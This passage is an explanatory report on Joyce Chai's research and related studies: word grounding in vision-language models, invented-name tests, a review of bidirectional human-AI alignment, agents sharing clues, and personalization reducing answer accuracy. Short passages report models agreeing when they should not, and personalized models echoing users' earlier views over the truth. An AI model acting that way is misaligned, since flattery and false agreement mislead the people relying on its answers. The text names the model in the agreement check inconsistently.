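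They trained a model called OctoBERT on about 30,000 photographs and 150,000 captions. Its training included explicit links between words in the captions and objects in the photographs. A second version did without these links in its main training, and the researchers fine-tuned it to make them afterwards. The results for 60 words that both versions had seen in training were as follows:

| Main training | Correct word | Correct place | Both |
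|---|---|---|---|
| Without word-object links | 63.9% | 44.0% | 28.9% |
| With word-object links | 66.9% | 66.8% | 47.0% |

The links made little difference to the choice of word but a large difference to finding the object. VisualBERT, an earlier model trained on more than six times as many images, both chose the right word and found the object only 28.5% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also reported that OctoBERT did better with a tenth of the training data, though their figures compare OctoBERT after 10,000 training steps with the other version after 100,000. OctoBERT was still better at finding objects, but the other version was slightly better at predicting words.

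The researchers had also chosen 31 words, including "elephant", and removed from the training set every picture and caption containing any of them. Given a photograph of three men on an elephant and a caption with "elephant" missing, OctoBERT predicted "animal" but drew its box in the right place. Across the 31 words, it found the object 61.3% of the time and supplied the missing word only 4.2% of the time.

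To teach it the names, the researchers gave it as few as eight captioned pictures per word, with no boxes. They scored the results with a measure that combines language and location:

score = −log P(word) − log(overlap)

P(word) is the probability that the model gives the correct word, and overlap runs from 0 to 1. A lower score is better. After eight pictures, OctoBERT's score for "pizza" fell from 10.70 to 1.47, while the version without the links reached 2.21.

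This resembles fast mapping, children's ability to form a first idea of a word's meaning after one or two encounters. But OctoBERT's language component had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which could have included these words. Eight pictures may have been enough to link "pizza" to an image because the model had learned much about how people use the word. A child often has to learn how people use a word and what it refers to at the same time.

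Surprisingly, OctoBERT was worse at predicting words that people rated as more familiar. Ma and colleagues suggested a reason, which is that wild animals and musical instruments are common in online pictures but rare in daily life. They also acknowledged that a box around an object cannot capture the full meaning of a verb, and that children learn partly by communicating with their caregivers.

ACL gave Ma and colleagues an Outstanding Paper Award for this work in 2023.

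### How grounding develops inside a model

OctoBERT and the MindCraft networks are now mainly of historical interest. They were small models built for particular tasks, and OctoBERT needed people to label which words went with which objects. Larger models that learn mostly by predicting the next word seem to learn some of these links without such labels. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) investigates how this happens.

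They began with transcripts of young children's conversations that included notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. "Book" in the notes and "book" in speech were therefore as different to the model as "book" and "horse", and it could connect them only by learning from the transcripts.

The researchers trained small models from scratch and tested them on 100 common nouns. In one test, the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", with the next word missing. The researchers measured the model's surprisal, which is −log P for the correct word and is higher when the model finds the word less likely. They then replaced the book in the notes with something else, such as a toy, and measured it again:

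gain = surprisal("book", given a toy) − surprisal("book", given a book)

A positive gain means that the right object in the scene helps the model predict the spoken word. The gain grew during training in Transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer design, but hardly at all in LSTMs. At first, the gain was closely related to how often the two forms of a word had appeared near each other in training. That relationship later weakened while the gain kept rising, so co-occurrence cannot fully explain the gain.

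Wu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, components of a Transformer that carry information from one part of the input to another. In a 12-layer model, some heads in the middle layers carried information from the object in the notes to the point where the model was about to predict the spoken word. Late in training, switching off these heads raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads resulted in 4.76. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers disabled the suspected cause and measured what changed.

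It is less clear whether this is evidence of grounding. The first experiment connects words with other words, and Wu and colleagues accept that it can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols together. They therefore repeated it with photographs and conversations about them, editing the relevant object out of each photograph for comparison. The gain was smaller, and switching off the corresponding heads again did more harm than switching off random ones.

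Wu and colleagues also found similar patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale vision-language model, but did not test whether those heads caused its behavior. The model's image component had already learned from text, so the source of any link is harder to isolate. They suggest that monitoring such heads could help detect when a model is about to describe something that isn't there, but they have not yet tried it.

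### New objects and invented names

A model that has learned thousands of names may still have trouble with a new one. Tür, Kamath and colleagues tested this with 90 invented names in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026). Chai coauthored the study, but researchers at McGill University and the Mila AI institute in Montreal led it.

Thirty of the names went with familiar things, such as "blomwich" for a chair. Another 30 went with mixtures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and the last 30 with objects unlike anything in the real world. The researchers used Google's image generators to make the pictures and then altered each one in 11 ways, for example by changing its color, deforming its shape or removing parts. They repeated each alteration up to 20 times, for a total of 19,176 images.

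In one test, five vision-language models received a set of captioned pictures, including one of an object with an invented name, and then had to name an altered version of that object. They used the invented names most for wholly unfamiliar objects and least for familiar ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to use the ordinary names. Children similarly tend to assume that a thing with a name doesn't need another.

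In another test, the models saw only the original and the altered picture and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same invented name. Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs, with three people rating each pair. People and models broadly agreed that missing or extra parts mattered a lot and color very little. But the models were much more likely to accept the same name for both pictures. By the tenth round of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

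People were also stricter about unfamiliar objects. By the last round, they rated these about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues relate this to a theory that people think familiar categories have an underlying nature that survives changes in appearance. A simpler explanation may be that people know from experience how much chairs can vary, but they had seen only one example of each new object.

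Some of the models' high ratings may come from a tendency to agree. The researchers asked one model, Qwen2-VL, whether the same name could apply to both objects in each of 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. It most often answered 3, but in 30% of cases it answered 6, meaning that it agreed. A robot with this tendency would cause the same problem as the one that replied "Got it" in Chai's 2014 experiment, because its partner would think they had settled on a name when they hadn't.

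The researchers ran this check on only one model, GPT-4o Mini. It is fairly small and dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. The researchers also checked 100 of the more complex image alterations by hand and found that 18% were faulty, so some of the gap between people and models could come from images that did not show the intended change.

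## Human-AI alignment: a literature review and Chai's public views

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human aims and values. Chai's experiments deal with a small part of it, since a robot that misidentifies the can a person means won't do what the person wants. In 2024 she joined a much broader project, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of more than 400 papers. In it, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue that research too often treats alignment as a fixed, one-way task in which developers fit AI to people. They want researchers to also study how people adapt to AI.

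The review has 24 authors. Hua Shen of the University of Michigan led it, with Tiffany Knearem of Google and Reshmi Ghosh of Microsoft leading two teams of readers. Chai, one of eight advisors, helped develop the definitions and the part of the framework about fitting AI to people, and advised on the analysis. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a later version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, has 21 authors, including Chai.

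### How the review worked

The team began with 34,213 papers, mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024, from leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,136. The team then kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers build human values into AI, or which interfaces help people work with it. Shen read and classified every paper, and 12 colleagues divided the papers among themselves so that each paper had a second reader.

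They sorted the research into two directions:

- **Fitting AI to people** covers choosing which values an AI system should follow, building them in and testing the result. For example, people rank several answers from a language model, and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones ranked highest.
- **Fitting people to AI** covers helping people understand, criticize, work with and adjust to AI. For example, someone might learn from a program's track record which of its answers to trust and which to check.

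Much of the research in the second direction is about helping people question AI systems, for example by teaching them to spot errors and audit the systems for bias. The direction's name is unfortunate, because it sounds like a demand for obedience. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations that AI developers considered effective didn't help people find a system's mistakes, a problem that testing the AI system alone would not have revealed.

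The review also shows gaps in the research. Most studies collected values through explicit feedback like ratings, and few inferred them from behavior. Automatic tests were much more common than tests involving people. Few papers dealt with teaching the public how AI works. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was a less capable assistant. Shen and colleagues warned that this might change, and it since has in many kinds of work.

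They also compiled a list of 69 human values, based on a standard psychological theory, and found no papers in their collection on several of them, including loyalty and protecting the environment.

The review shows what researchers have studied, within the limits of its search, but not whether helping people adapt to AI makes AI safer or whether two-way alignment works better than one-way alignment, because it tested neither. The shortage of papers on people adapting to AI is partly a result of the selection, since four of the six questions were about fitting AI to people. The team also excluded work on physical robots, speech, games and autonomous vehicles, which would have ruled out most of Chai's experiments. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim for a complete collection and that they concentrated on computing, though psychology and other fields also study alignment.

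### The objection to adapting people

The most serious objection to asking people to adapt is that they may lose the ability to tell whether AI is serving them well. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "epistemic drift", in which people gradually adopt a machine's criteria and ways of reasoning and become worse at judging its advice. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another literature review, discusses the related idea of moral deskilling, where long contact with autonomous systems harms people's morals.

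Suppose a teacher uses a program to help grade essays, and after a year their scores match much more often. The program may have learned what the teacher values, or the teacher may have started to prefer whatever the program scores highly. The level of agreement alone doesn't show which happened.

Shen and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. Their closest reply is that they define adaptation to include criticism. They want people to think critically about AI "instead of relying on AI blindly", and call for monitoring tools and for override controls that let people halt or redirect a system.

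This is a good answer to the charge that they want people to submit to AI, but it doesn't solve the problem of drift, because a person whose standards have shifted may see no reason to use the override. The review's own claims support a stronger version of the objection. Shen and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't simply follow people's preferences, partly because preferences adapt to circumstances. They recommend aligning AI with values instead, but also say that using AI changes people's values. They recommend monitoring these changes and preparing AI for them, but they still need a way to tell whether a change in values is an improvement or merely fits the AI system better.

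Some experimental evidence supports mutual adaptation, though it doesn't settle this question either. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that the two sides worked together 46% better when both adapted. But the experiment used simulated people, and the paper raises the question of how far AI should be allowed to shape human behavior.

### Agents that must share information

In 2025, Chai coauthored two studies that test narrower parts of the problem. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) returns to MindCraft's subject, partners who know different things.

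They turned a logic puzzle into a game for two players on opposite sides of a table. The players must put each object into the right one of four bins, but each player can reach only two of them. A clue might be that two objects belong in the same bin or in diagonally opposite ones. Each player has only some of the clues and doesn't know which ones the other has. On each turn, a player can move an object, share a clue or ask for one. Some objects start on the wrong side, so the players have to pass them across the middle.

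The researchers trained three small open language models on about 10,000 example moves each and tested pairs of identical agents on 300 new games. They varied whether the agents could ask for clues, volunteer them, do both or neither. They also tried adding a checker, an ordinary program that needs no training. The model proposes four moves, and the checker picks the first that obeys the rules, doesn't repeat old information and fits the known clues. The checker can also combine clues, so if a bear belongs with a cup and the cup with a ball, it rejects a move that separates the bear from the ball.

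These are the success rates for one of the models, Llama 3.1-8B:

| What the agents could do | Wrote out reasoning first | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | Yes | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | Yes | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer only | Yes | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | Yes | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Neither | No | 84.7% | 94.3% |

In the last row, the agents that neither communicated nor wrote out their reasoning did best, which weakens the case that communication is necessary. Peng and colleagues explain that these agents had memorized likely sequences of moves and kept trying until something worked. Wrong guesses do little harm in this game because there are only four bins and the game rejects wrong placements. Guessing would be a much worse strategy for a robot handling glassware, where a mistake could break something.

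Among the agents that did write out their reasoning, being able to ask was especially useful. Volunteering information was harder to do well, perhaps because an agent has to work out what its partner doesn't know. When agents could only volunteer, 79% of the clues they shared were redundant. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a later study of language models that each hold different information, sets a stricter standard, under which a message is useful only if the partner's resulting action fits what the speaker privately knows.

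Pairs with different abilities also had trouble. When one agent could only volunteer clues and the other could share them only when asked, the pair succeeded in 41% of games, even with the checker. The second agent could not share its clues because its partner had no way to ask for them.

Thirty people then played 12 games each with four versions of the agent, all using the checker:

| Agent's abilities | Success rate | Average steps |
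|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | 92.2% | 19.0 |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 87.8% | 19.1 |
| Volunteer only | 77.8% | 22.1 |
| Neither | 91.1% | 18.8 |

The silent agent looks as good as the most communicative one on these figures, but it made nearly twice as many rejected placements (3.64 per game against 1.92), and people found it the most confusing. They sent it about three messages per game, as many as they sent the communicative agent, although it never replied. The difference in confusion is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the rejected placements are firmer evidence.

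The study mainly concerns the first of the review's directions, since the researchers trained agents to exchange information in ways that suit a partner. The trial with people also supports the review's criticism of automatic tests, because success rates alone would not have shown the confusion. The study reveals less about how people adapt, because participants didn't know which version they were playing with. This made the comparison fairer but gave them little chance to learn any one partner's habits.

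### Accuracy and personal preferences

Aligning AI with people can mean adapting it to one person's tastes, and many chatbots let users save their preferences. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, September 2025) tests whether such personalization makes answers less accurate. Chai and her Michigan colleague Rada Mihalcea advised on the study.

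The researchers took multiple-choice questions from three existing tests of knowledge and common sense, so each had a correct answer whatever the user's tastes. They gave 14 models the questions with and without a preference, such as a liking for concise answers. Their main measure was the breakage rate:

breakage rate = correct answers that became wrong with the preference / all answers correct without it

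The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. Larger models generally did better, and newer models may do better still. Asking the models to reason step by step or criticize their own answers gave mixed results.

The harm also depended on the type of preference. On short factual questions, a preference for clear or concise answers did the least harm, while a preference for context or practical examples did more. On multi-step reasoning questions, a request for brevity could make a model skip a necessary step.

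These rates probably overstate how often a preference made a model get the facts wrong. The scoring relied on finding a lettered choice in each response, and Okite and colleagues noticed that models were less likely to give one when they had a preference to follow. A response could therefore count as wrong because of its format. The breakage rate also leaves out wrong answers that became right, so it doesn't measure the overall loss of accuracy.

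The researchers addressed this by having one model answer the question without seeing the preference and another edit the answer to suit the user. For Llama-70B, this cut the breakage rate from 5.6% to just over 1%. Across four models, it reduced the combined rate of wrong answers and ignored preferences by 13% to 46%.

This design is sensible when preferences are about style, but it seems less suitable when they should change the substance of the answer. For example, if a vegan asks for a dinner recipe and the first draft is built around chicken, light editing won't be enough.

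For the review's first direction, the study shows that accuracy and attention to preferences, both of which people want from AI, can conflict. For the second, it suggests users should know that a saved style preference can change whether an answer is right, though the study didn't test whether people notice. This awareness matters more when a system also remembers users' opinions. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalized models often give answers that match a user's earlier statements rather than the truth, which could reinforce the user's mistakes.

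### Chai's own statements

Chai's clearest public account of what she wants AI to do is on her university page, which is undated but lists a post she held until 2025. She writes that she is excited about language technology that is "sensorimotor-grounded, pragmatically-rich, and cognitively-motivated", meaning that it should connect words with sensing and movement, take account of what people mean in context, and draw on how people think. She describes her recent work as helping people communicate with robots and other embodied agents. Her advanced AI course is about agents that can "communicate, learn, reason, and act".

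She has also helped promote two-way alignment. The machine learning conference ICLR held a workshop on the subject on April 27, 2025. The workshop's page, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), lists Chai among 15 people. The entry for the *Opening Remarks* (Shen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists her as one of four speakers but doesn't include what they said. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), a plan for a related workshop in Barcelona in April 2026, builds on the same framework, though Chai is not one of its authors.

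Chai's university page does not discuss catastrophic risk or regulation. The 2024 review mentions the possibility that badly aligned AI could threaten humanity's existence, but it attributes this to other researchers, and it is a joint text by 24 people rather than a statement of her own view.
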